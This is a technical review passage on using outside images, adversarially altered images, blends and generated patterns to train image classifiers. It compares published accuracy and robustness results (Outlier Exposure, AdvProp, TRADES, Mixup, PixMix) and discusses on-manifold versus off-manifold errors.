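
Outlier Exposure doesn't protect against someone who alters the outside photograph. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random outside photograph gets a lower confidence than a random ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing. They let an attacker change each outside photograph to raise its confidence. The total change was limited to an amount that, if spread evenly, would shift each value by fewer than 5 brightness levels out of 255.

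They compared training on altered outside photographs with a uniform label, training on altered ordinary photographs with their own labels, and training on both together. These are the results for CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy against changes half as large.

| Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
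| Outlier Exposure, unaltered photographs | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Altered outside photographs | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Altered ordinary photographs | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Both | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

The network in the third row correctly classified 52.3% of the attacked test photographs, which is surprising because the only altered pictures in its training data showed things outside the CIFAR-10 classes and were labelled as undecided. The effect was weaker on house numbers (28.8%) and on a version of ImageNet with broader classes (6.2%, under a larger attack). This kind of training was also unstable and failed with the larger network that Augustin and colleagues used in the other rows, so the third row comes from a smaller one.

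Augustin and colleagues attribute the robustness to training on altered outside images, which stops spurious features from changing the network's confidence. The same features occur in ordinary photographs. If they are right, outside images might also help on ordinary photographs that nobody has attacked.

### Why a uniform label shrinks shared features

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, developed this explanation into a method for raising accuracy. They distinguish a desirable feature z₁, strongly tied to the class, from an undesirable feature z₂, which the network uses because of its biases or because it had too few training photographs. A patch of texture could be an undesirable feature.

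They assume that outside images share the undesirable feature but not the desirable one. The desirable feature, z₁, therefore stays close to zero on average in these images, while the undesirable feature, z₂, takes large positive or negative values. For two classes, the classifier outputs the probability p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂), and the uniform label is a target of 0.5.

The gradient of the loss for w₂ is the average of (p − 0.5)z₂ over the outside images. Suppose w₂ is positive and the network relies mainly on z₂:

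- If z₂ is positive, p is above 0.5, so both factors are positive and so is their product.
- If z₂ is negative, p is below 0.5, so both factors are negative and their product is again positive.

The gradient is positive either way, so training lowers w₂. If w₂ starts negative, the signs reverse and training raises it, so w₂ moves towards zero in both cases. For example, with w₂ = 1 and two outside images at z₂ = 2 and z₂ = −2, p is 0.88 for the first image and 0.12 for the second. Each image contributes 0.38 × 2 = 0.76 to the average gradient, and a training step of size 0.1 reduces w₂ from 1 to about 0.92.

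The gradient for w₁ is the average of (p − 0.5)z₁. If p depends almost entirely on z₂, and z₁ varies independently around zero, the positive and negative values cancel. The outside images then don't change w₁, and training on the labelled photographs can still increase it.

The mechanism is the same as in the earlier two-feature example, but with many images instead of one. The cancellation is only approximate, because once w₁ has grown, it also affects p, and any variation of z₁ in the outside images pulls w₁ down by the same argument. Lee and colleagues show this for adversarial training, where an attacker shifts each feature by an amount λ. If η is the average strength of the undesirable features in outside images, the pull on their weights is about (η + λ)/2, compared with λ/2 for the desirable feature, so all the weights shrink, but the undesirable ones shrink faster. The balance between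 the two losses matters because training on the labelled photographs must offset the decrease in w₁.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

To test this, Lee and colleagues filled half of each batch with labelled photographs and half with outside images under a uniform label. They compared the resulting networks with ones trained only on labelled photographs, using the same batch size and number of steps. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs. The second task uses ten ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels.

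| Task | Outside images | Few labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2,500 or 50,000 labels) | None | 65.44% | 94.46% |
| | House numbers | 68.56% | 94.45% |
| | Frames from *The Simpsons* | 70.08% | 94.43% |
| | 80 Million Tiny Images | 72.49% | 95.20% |
| Ten ImageNet classes (100 or 9,894 labels) | None | 37.90% | 86.93% |
| | VisDA-17, objects without backgrounds | 36.21% | 86.71% |
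| | Places365, scenes | 41.84% | 88.37% |
| | The other 990 ImageNet classes | 42.18% | 87.88% |

The gains were large with few labels. Even house numbers, which are unrelated to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, added three points. With all the labels, only the related photographs still helped on CIFAR-10, by 0.74 points, and the other two collections had no effect. This matches the theory, because a network with few training photographs has more accidental features to unlearn. The results also agree with an incidental finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start misclassified 4.26% of test images, compared with 5.16% without them.

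The small differences in the last column need some caution because Lee and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy each network reached during training, which makes every figure slightly too high.

The VisDA-17 pictures lowered accuracy on the ImageNet task, although at 160 × 160 pixels they raised it from 33.36% to 35.93%. Lee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given collection will help before trying it. They suspect that simple pictures without backgrounds contain fewer of the undesirable features. In another test, all ten classes were dog breeds. At 64 × 64 pixels with all the labels, outside images gave no gain (75.77% without them, 75.17% and 75.63% with them). This is probably because shrinking the pictures had already removed much of what separates one breed from another, and a network with too few features can't benefit from losing more.

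Mixup, another simple method, trains on blends of two labelled photographs and their labels. It cut the CIFAR-10 error from 5.54% to 4.11%, while outside images cut it to 4.80%. Using both cut it to 3.88%, so outside images still help when added to Mixup, but a developer with plenty of labels would get more from trying Mixup first.

### Robust accuracy

Lee and colleagues also combined outside images with adversarial training, using a method they describe as practically identical to that of Augustin and colleagues. They tested it with PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. An image counts as correct under AutoAttack only if the classifier still labels it correctly after all four attacks.

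| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.48% | 49.92% | 48.29% |
| With outside photographs | 86.63% | 56.77% | 49.98% |
| With CutMix, no outside photographs | 89.35% | 53.39% | 49.05% |

Outside photographs added 6.85 points under PGD but only 1.69 under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent gain disappears under a stronger attack. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the outside images five times as much weight. Robust accuracy rose from 57.45% to 59.48% under a short PGD attack but fell from 52.65% to 51.24% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. They attribute this to outside images containing few of the features that the stronger attacks exploit.

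The 1.69-point gain is probably real, since the gain was 1.80 points with a different form of adversarial training under AutoAttack and 5.49 points on the ten ImageNet classes. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training photograph into another, produced about half of the CIFAR-10 gain. It also raised test accuracy, while outside photographs lowered it.

### Noise and fooling images

Lee and colleagues used photographs, cartoon frames and pictures of products and other objects as outside images, but no noise or fooling images. Their argument requires outside images to contain the undesirable features and lack the desirable ones.

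Noise clearly lacks the desirable features, but it may not contain many undesirable ones either. The networks of Hein and colleagues give some evidence, because half of their training images were noise. These are their error rates on ordinary test images:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
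| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

Plain noise never helped by more than 0.03 points and twice made the classifier worse. Worst-case noise gave one improvement of 0.43 points, on CIFAR-10, but without figures for variation between runs it is hard to say whether that was luck. All these networks had the full set of labels, so the experiment does not test the case where outside images help most.

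Noise may still be useful if it shares the right statistics with the data. In the Universum experiment, each pixel of the noise images was drawn from its own distribution in the training digits. The images had no strokes and no dependence between neighbouring pixels, yet adding them to 3,000 training digits cut the error from 0.83% to 0.64%. The classifier was an SVM separating two classes of digit, and the result may not carry over to deep networks and photographs.

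Fooling images have the opposite problem. They contain features that the network relies on, since it gives one class a probability near 1 with no object present, so the gradient on each image is large. But some of those features may be desirable. The orange and blue of the evolved "starfish", for example, are fair evidence of a starfish in real photographs. A uniform label would weaken them along with any accidental texture that also raised the score. Lee and colleagues' theory doesn't settle which effect would be larger, and none of the experiments described here trained on evolved patterns with a uniform label. Replacing the Tiny Images with such patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 2,500 labels would test this directly.

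## Altered images that keep their source's label

Adversarial training, which gives each altered photograph its source's label, remains the most effective defence against adversarial examples. Whether training on these images also helps a classifier with unaltered photographs depends on the size of the change, the amount of data and some details of the network.

### Training against the worst change nearby

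Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the set of weights, x a training photograph, y its label, L the loss and δ a change to the pixels. The set Δ contains the permitted changes, usually those that move no pixel value by more than ε. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph. The label y stays the same. In practice, training alternates between one or a few gradient steps on the pixels and one step on the weights.

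Suppose one round uses an image with three pixels and a classifier with two classes. The score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1, and the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 0.8, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 69%. The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel is (0.69 − 1) times the pixel's weight, or −0.93, 0.62 and −0.31. The gradient-sign method uses only the signs of these values. With ε = 0.2, it lowers the first and third pixels by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The score drops to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so the classifier now picks the wrong class.

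Training then treats the altered image as an ordinary positive example. With a step size of 1, the weights become 3.24, −1.76 and 1.12, and the constant rises from −1 to −0.40. The classifier now gives the altered image a 60% probability of being positive and the original 84%.

The attack lowered the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, adversarial training amounts to subtracting this quantity from every image's score in favour of its correct class. It therefore discourages large weights on pixels that carry little information about the class. An ordinary penalty on absolute weights has a similar effect, but it stays in place throughout training, whereas this one fades once the classifier is confident enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the ordinary penalty to the first layer of a digit network,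 even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the error on the training digits above 5%. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

### Gains on digits

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the altered and unaltered digits equal weight in the loss. The error on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits.

They then moved to the larger network, with 1,600 units per layer. Its error on unaltered validation digits was too flat to be a good guide to when to stop training. The error on altered validation digits was still changing, so they used that to choose the number of epochs and retrained on all 60,000 digits. Four runs ended at 0.77% error and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since the larger network had done worse than the smaller one with ordinary training. The average was the best published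 result for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an unrelated method.

Adversarial training also reduced the error on gradient-sign attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why random changes are so inefficient at producing errors. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the image. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 values, the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. Only one in a hundred of these random changes causes an error, even though they are more than 20 times as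 long as the shortest change that would, and the gradient gives the direction of that shortest change. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this linear relationship.

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) argued for larger and more varied changes. They pushed each digit away from its own class and towards each of the nine others in turn, and found the smallest change that altered the network's answer. In one version, they made that change 5% larger. All the images kept their source's label.

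| Images added to MNIST | Error on ordinary test digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.937% |
| Gradient-sign images | 0.790% |
| Smallest changes towards nine other classes | 0.683% |
| The same changes, 5% larger | 0.673% |
| A million digits, slightly shifted and distorted | 0.697% |

The baseline network trained for 10,000 steps and the networks with adversarial images trained for 20,000 more, so longer training may explain part of the drop from 0.937%. The gap between 0.683% and 0.673% is well within the variation between runs. Still, variety seems to have helped, and training on about 340,000 adversarial images worked at least as well as training on a million ordinary distortions.

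### The cost on photographs

On photographs the effect is usually the opposite. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on training sets of increasing size. With few training images, adversarial training raised test accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with the full training sets, adversarial training gave lower test accuracy than ordinary training. Stronger attacks made the drop in accuracy larger, and it remained when they mixed unaltered images into each batch.

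*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors of a network under attack into two parts. Natural errors are images the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Boundary errors are images it classifies correctly until someone alters them, because the decision boundary is close enough for the attacker's changes to cross it. The paper's method, TRADES, penalizes boundary errors separately. The table applies this split to CIFAR-10 results from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

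| Training | Wrong without an attack | Right until attacked | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 55.4% |

Each method moves decision boundaries away from a large share of the photographs but puts some others on the wrong side. This trade-off is worthwhile for someone who expects attacks, but not for someone who cares only about test accuracy, because the test error rate nearly triples.

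### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which no amount of data removes the conflict. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean just above zero for class +1 or just below zero for class −1.

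A classifier can average 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the weak means, which cuts this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

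A classifier can't combine the two advantages. After the attack, a typical example of class +1 has a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. It looks exactly like an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong, and high test accuracy requires it to follow the weak features. In this model, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered examples. A classifier with 99% test accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

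Raghunathan and colleagues object that people can classify photographs without a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because researchers choose changes too small for people to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A network that gives up those features may lose accuracy that people never had. I think neither argument settles the matter, because people's accuracy shows that a robust classifier can be good, but not that it can be as accurate as the best fragile one.

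### A correct label that makes the rule worse

Raghunathan and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a perfect rule exists and every extra label is right. Suppose a program must predict a number from three features, and the true rule is 4x₁ + 0x₂ + x₃. Its only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many rules fit this example, and the program picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That gives weights of 0, 0 and 1. The first weight is off by 4, and the other two are right.

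If we now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 4, the first two weights have to add up to 4. The smallest such pair is 2 and 2. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by 2.

Whether the extra example helps depends on how much each feature varies in the test data. If the features average zero, the test error is each feature's squared weight error times its variance, summed over the features. With a variance of 1 for both features, the extra example lowers the test error from 16 to 8. If the second feature has a variance of 10 instead, the extra example raises the test error from 16 to 44 (4 + 40).

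The harm occurs because the program keeps its weights small, which spreads the new information over both features regardless of how much each matters on real data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a correct extra example cannot raise the test error if all features vary equally and independently, or if the training examples together determine every weight.

They also give an example closer to adversarial training, in which a smooth curve is fitted to a few points on a staircase, the true function. With the original points alone, the curve is a straight line that follows the staircase well overall. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point, which keep the original's value, forces the curve to be flat near each point. The curve then bends between the points and has large errors in regions with few of them.

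If this account is right, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images from adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues, however, saw a gain in accuracy turn into a loss as they added data. Both findings can be true if the loss first grows and then shrinks, and Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that found this pattern for weak attacks.

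Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled photographs. An ordinary network labels them, and a second network then trains on these and the original labelled photographs, including altered copies. They prove that this removes the trade-off for linear regression. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised test accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network trained on the same pictures reached 96.4%, so robust training still lowered test accuracy by 4.6 points, down from 7.9.

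The effect on test accuracy also depends on the kind of change. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts instead of small pixel changes, test accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Picking them at random gave 95.1%, so searching for the worst one made almost no difference to test accuracy.

### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) report the clearest gain from adversarial examples on a large labelled collection. They suspected that batch normalisation caused the usual loss of accuracy. This step, which many networks apply after each layer, rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch of images and stores running averages of both for later use. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from ordinary ones, so if a batch contains both kinds, the stored averages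 fit neither.

Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of statistics:

1. Take a batch of photographs and attack the network while it uses the auxiliary set.
2. Run the photographs through the network with the main set, and the altered copies with the auxiliary set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of image share.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary set.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ResNets, a common family of networks, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels.

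| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

The gains were similar on EfficientNets, a newer family of networks that runs from B0, the smallest, to B7. AdvProp raised B7 from 84.5% to 85.2% and a still larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best ImageNet result without extra data. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues chose the best of four attack strengths for each network on the same images they used to report accuracy. That could account for a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but not for the gain on B7, which was at least 0.5 points at every strength.

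Small networks did best with weak attacks. Increasing the changes from one brightness level to four lowered B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.1% but raised B7's from 85.0% to 85.2%. This fits the earlier point about capacity, since a small network has less capacity to spare for difficult images.

The separate statistics matter less for large EfficientNets. Adversarial training with shared statistics took B7 to 85.1%, almost the same as AdvProp, but on B0 it was 0.9 points behind. Xie and colleagues then ran ordinary photographs through trained AdvProp networks with the wrong set of statistics. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for B7, which suggests that larger networks represent the two kinds of image more similarly. Size doesn't fully explain this, because the largest ResNet still lost accuracy with shared statistics. Xie and colleagues also attribute the difference from earlier failures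 to their use of weaker attacks, since previous work had allowed changes of 16 levels.

AdvProp's advantage over shared statistics was clearer on harder images. B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs, was 37.7% with ordinary training, 40.4% with shared statistics and 44.7% with AdvProp. Its error score on artificially corrupted photographs fell from 59.4 with ordinary training to 56.0 with shared statistics and 52.9 with AdvProp.

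Plain adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on some corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both raised average accuracy over a range of corruptions on CIFAR-10. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

AdvProp's main drawback is the amount of computing needed to attack every batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a version given only enough computing for 15 epochs, in which accuracy fell to 66.8%. It then proposes a way to make and use the adversarial images with less computing. A fair test of AdvProp would therefore give ordinary training the same amount of computing.

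Transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to split. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann et al., 2021) adapted the approach for them. It altered images at several scales, from single pixels to large patches, and switched off the same parts of the network for each photograph and its altered copy. The paper also reported higher ImageNet accuracy, so the benefit doesn't depend on batch normalisation.

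### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

AdvProp uses adversarial images to raise test accuracy. Networks trained to resist strong attacks still lose some test accuracy, although less than they used to. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on adversarial ones. It keeps a running average of their weights and periodically restarts both copies from that average. The table gives test accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

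| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Two copies, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74% / 25.64% | 66.66% / 26.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 34.96% | 65.48% / 35.88% |

Both measures improved in every row, so plain adversarial training had left room for improvement on both. The tables don't include an undefended network, but as a rough comparison, Xie and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about 11 points more than the best figure here.

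*VanillaBench* (2026) measures this loss of accuracy. Its robust ImageNet classifiers get between 50% and 84% of unaltered photographs right, against 93.58% for the reference classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but robust networks are still substantially less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

Adjusting the mixture of images gives only limited control over the trade-off between test accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on a range of attack strengths, including unaltered photographs as one level. Doubling the sampling weight of unaltered photographs raised a wide network's test accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 48.27% to 46.63%. With the smaller ResNet-18, both accuracies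 rose by about one percentage point. As of October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### Blends of two photographs

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes each training image from two sources and keeps both labels:

x̃ = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b

ỹ = λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each blend. If x_a shows a dog, x_b shows a cat and λ is 0.7, the target is 70% dog and 30% cat. The method doesn't require an attack or gradients with respect to the pixels. It trains the network to change its prediction gradually along the line between two photographs, whereas ordinary training lets the prediction switch anywhere along that line.

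The target describes how the program made the picture, which may not match what people see in it. Collins and colleagues asked people to judge such blends in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2023) and found that their perceptions did not consistently match the mixing proportions. Early tests showed signs that training on people's own answers could make classifiers more reliable, particularly when the labels included how unsure people were. A graded answer does not require people to mark one exact boundary between two digits, which Baum and Lang's volunteers had struggled to do.

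A blend that looks like a third class is a more serious problem. For instance, a faint 3 over a faint 6 can look much like an 8. Guo and colleagues called this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-of-Manifold Regularization* (2019), because the blend lies among real images with a different label.

Suppose images of class A sit at 0 on a line, class B at 10 and class C at 5. An equal blend of A and B also sits at 5, with a target of 50% A and 50% B. If the training set has as many of these blends as real C images, the network minimizes its average loss at that point by predicting 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. It still classifies C images correctly, but with less confidence than it would without the blends. Once the blends outnumber the real C images by more than two to one, A and B each get a higher probability than C, and the network misclassifies every C image.

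Guo and colleagues address this by learning which mixing proportions are safe, using a second network that detects when a blend collides with a real image. Off-manifold blends are harmless here because they don't coincide with real photographs that have different labels.

Blended images can also be useful under another label. Sinha and colleagues benefited from using them as examples of unnatural images, and Weston and colleagues from using them as examples on which the classifier should be undecided. The right label therefore depends on what the developer wants the network to learn from the blend.

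Blending has been less successful at avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Interpolated adversarial training applies Mixup to both ordinary and adversarial images. Raghunathan and colleagues list it at 93.6% test accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues ran it on WRN-32-10, its test accuracy was only 0.72 points higher than adversarial training's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.88 points lower. The two papers use different networks and attacks, but Wang and colleagues trained and tested both methods under the same conditions.

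### Patterns mixed into photographs

*PixMix*, by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2022), uses pictures much like fooling images in training without having to label them. It mixes each photograph with fractals and feature visualisations over several rounds, by adding or multiplying pixel values, and keeps the photograph's label. A feature visualisation is a picture adjusted by gradient ascent until it strongly activates part of a network. Nguyen and colleagues made their gradient-ascent fooling images in much the same way, but maximised the probability of a class.

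A network trained on an image of a dog with a swirling pattern over it, labelled "dog", has to ignore the pattern, whereas an extra "none of these" class for such patterns would require the network to recognise them. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues reported improvements on several measures together, including accuracy on corrupted images, the reliability of the network's confidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence that structured synthetic patterns can be useful training material when laid over photographs, but it doesn't show whether they are useful on their own.

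### When the copied label is wrong

All these methods rely on the assumption that altering an image doesn't change its correct label. Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It must fail at some point as the alterations get larger, because a large enough alteration can turn any image into any other.

Copied labels contradict each other when images from different classes are altered into the same picture. If each pixel can change by at most ε, an attacker can do this to two images exactly when they differ by no more than 2ε at every pixel. MNIST's pixels run from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.5 every digit can become the same flat grey. That grey picture would then carry all ten labels, and a classifier would get the lowest average loss by giving each digit 10%, as it would with a uniform label. With ε = 0.25, a 3 and an 8 can't become the same picture if one has solid ink somewhere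 that the other is blank.

A label can become wrong well before that point, because a picture may stop looking like a dog without matching any altered cat. That may be why Ding and colleagues' classifier learned distorted photographs much better when they were labelled as an extra class than when they kept the source's label. Raghunathan and colleagues report a proof by Min and colleagues that the trade-off with test accuracy persists even with unlimited data when changes are large enough to alter the true answer.

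The size of the largest pixel change is a poor measure of how different an altered image looks to people, so Rozsa and colleagues used a similarity score that aligns the altered image with the original, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure. Gradient-sign images had smaller maximum changes than some of the others but scored as less similar to the originals, because the method alters almost the whole picture, including the background. On MNIST, training on images with intermediate scores worked better than training only on the most similar or the least similar ones.

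For ImageNet, they made 300,000 altered images and discarded about 50,000 that scored 0.99 or lower. They report an improvement from training on the rest, but their stated gain per added image would total 52 percentage points over all 250,000, so that figure must be wrong.

Filtering either keeps an altered image with its full label or discards it. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead adjusts the label to the size of the change. An unchanged image keeps its source's label, and as the change grows, the target moves gradually towards equal probability for every class. The network learns to be less confident about images further from their source, and can then reject heavily altered images by their low confidence.

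## On-manifold and off-manifold training images compared

Most of the altered photographs in adversarial training probably lie off the natural-image manifold, but they may be useful instead because they lie close to a misplaced decision boundary. Images on the manifold can also lie close to such a boundary.

The two-feature classifier, with weights 4 and 3, gives a positive example at (1, −2) only a 12% probability of being positive. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is therefore −0.88, and training on the example moves the boundary. A positive image at (1, 2) has a score of 10 and a gradient of about −0.00005, so training on it barely changes the weights. Neither gradient depends on whether a camera could produce the image. The manifold only determines which measure can improve. If x₂ is zero in every natural image, only robust accuracy can improve, but if natural images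 vary in x₂, test accuracy can improve too.

### Keeping an attack on the manifold

To test this on images, researchers need adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They approximate it with a generator g, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. An ordinary attack changes the pixels, whereas an on-manifold attack changes the code:

maximise over ζ the loss L(g(z + ζ), y), with ζ no larger than a set limit

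The attack has four steps:

1. Start from a random code, or find one that reproduces a given photograph.
2. Generate the image, run the classifier on it and compute the loss.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat until the classifier makes a mistake or the change reaches the limit.

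Suppose the generator turns a single number z into the two-pixel image (z, z²), so its images form a curve. The classifier's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, and all images near z = 1 belong to the positive class. At z = 1 the image is (1, 1) and the score is 1, which correctly places it in the positive class. The on-manifold attack increases z, and the score reaches zero at z = 1.5, where the image is (1.5, 2.25), a distance of 1.35 from the original.

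An attack on the pixels can reach the decision boundary with a much smaller change. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.77, 1.15), only 0.277 from the original. The generator can't produce the image at that point, and the closest one it can produce is 0.275 away, so nearly all of the change was off the curve. This distance to the closest image on the manifold is the natural measure of how far an adversarial example has left it.

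### Errors on the manifold and off it

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) studied both kinds of attack in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Some of their images were synthetic and had a known manifold, so they could measure distance from it without a learned approximation. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

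Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, which supports the assumption Feinman and colleagues had made. But adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues describe these as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on ordinary test images. Training on these on-manifold examples improved test accuracy. They consider robustness to pixel attacks a different goal, which doesn't have to conflict with accuracy. The networks in the previous section usually lost test accuracy when they trained on strong pixel attacks, so the conflict remains common even if it is avoidable in principle.

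A learned manifold is only an approximation. A generator may be unable to produce some real photographs and may produce pictures that no camera would. An unaltered photograph that the generator can't reproduce exactly also appears to be off the manifold, so an adversarial example's distance from the manifold means little unless researchers compare it with those of unaltered images. A large change to the code can also turn a shirt into a dress, which makes the copied label wrong. The synthetic images avoid the approximation problem, but they are much simpler than photographs.

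On-manifold errors matter for the dispute over what causes adversarial examples. One explanation is that a classifier works well on the manifold and becomes unreliable just outside it, where it had no training images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this can't be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too. They also describe an older proposal by Tanay and Griffin, in which the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. The two-feature classifier with w₂ = 3 has such a tilted boundary.

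### Many directions lead to the boundary

If only a few directions led from a photograph to a nearby decision boundary, a small number of training images might be enough to correct the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many such directions there are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer. They then repeated the search, keeping each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random directions between these.

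The distance grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. With ordinary training, the changes were still hard to see after 50 directions. The boundary usually stayed close between the measured directions too, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. But Paiton and colleagues could use only boundary points within the permitted range of pixel values. They found such points in at least 40% of the random directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

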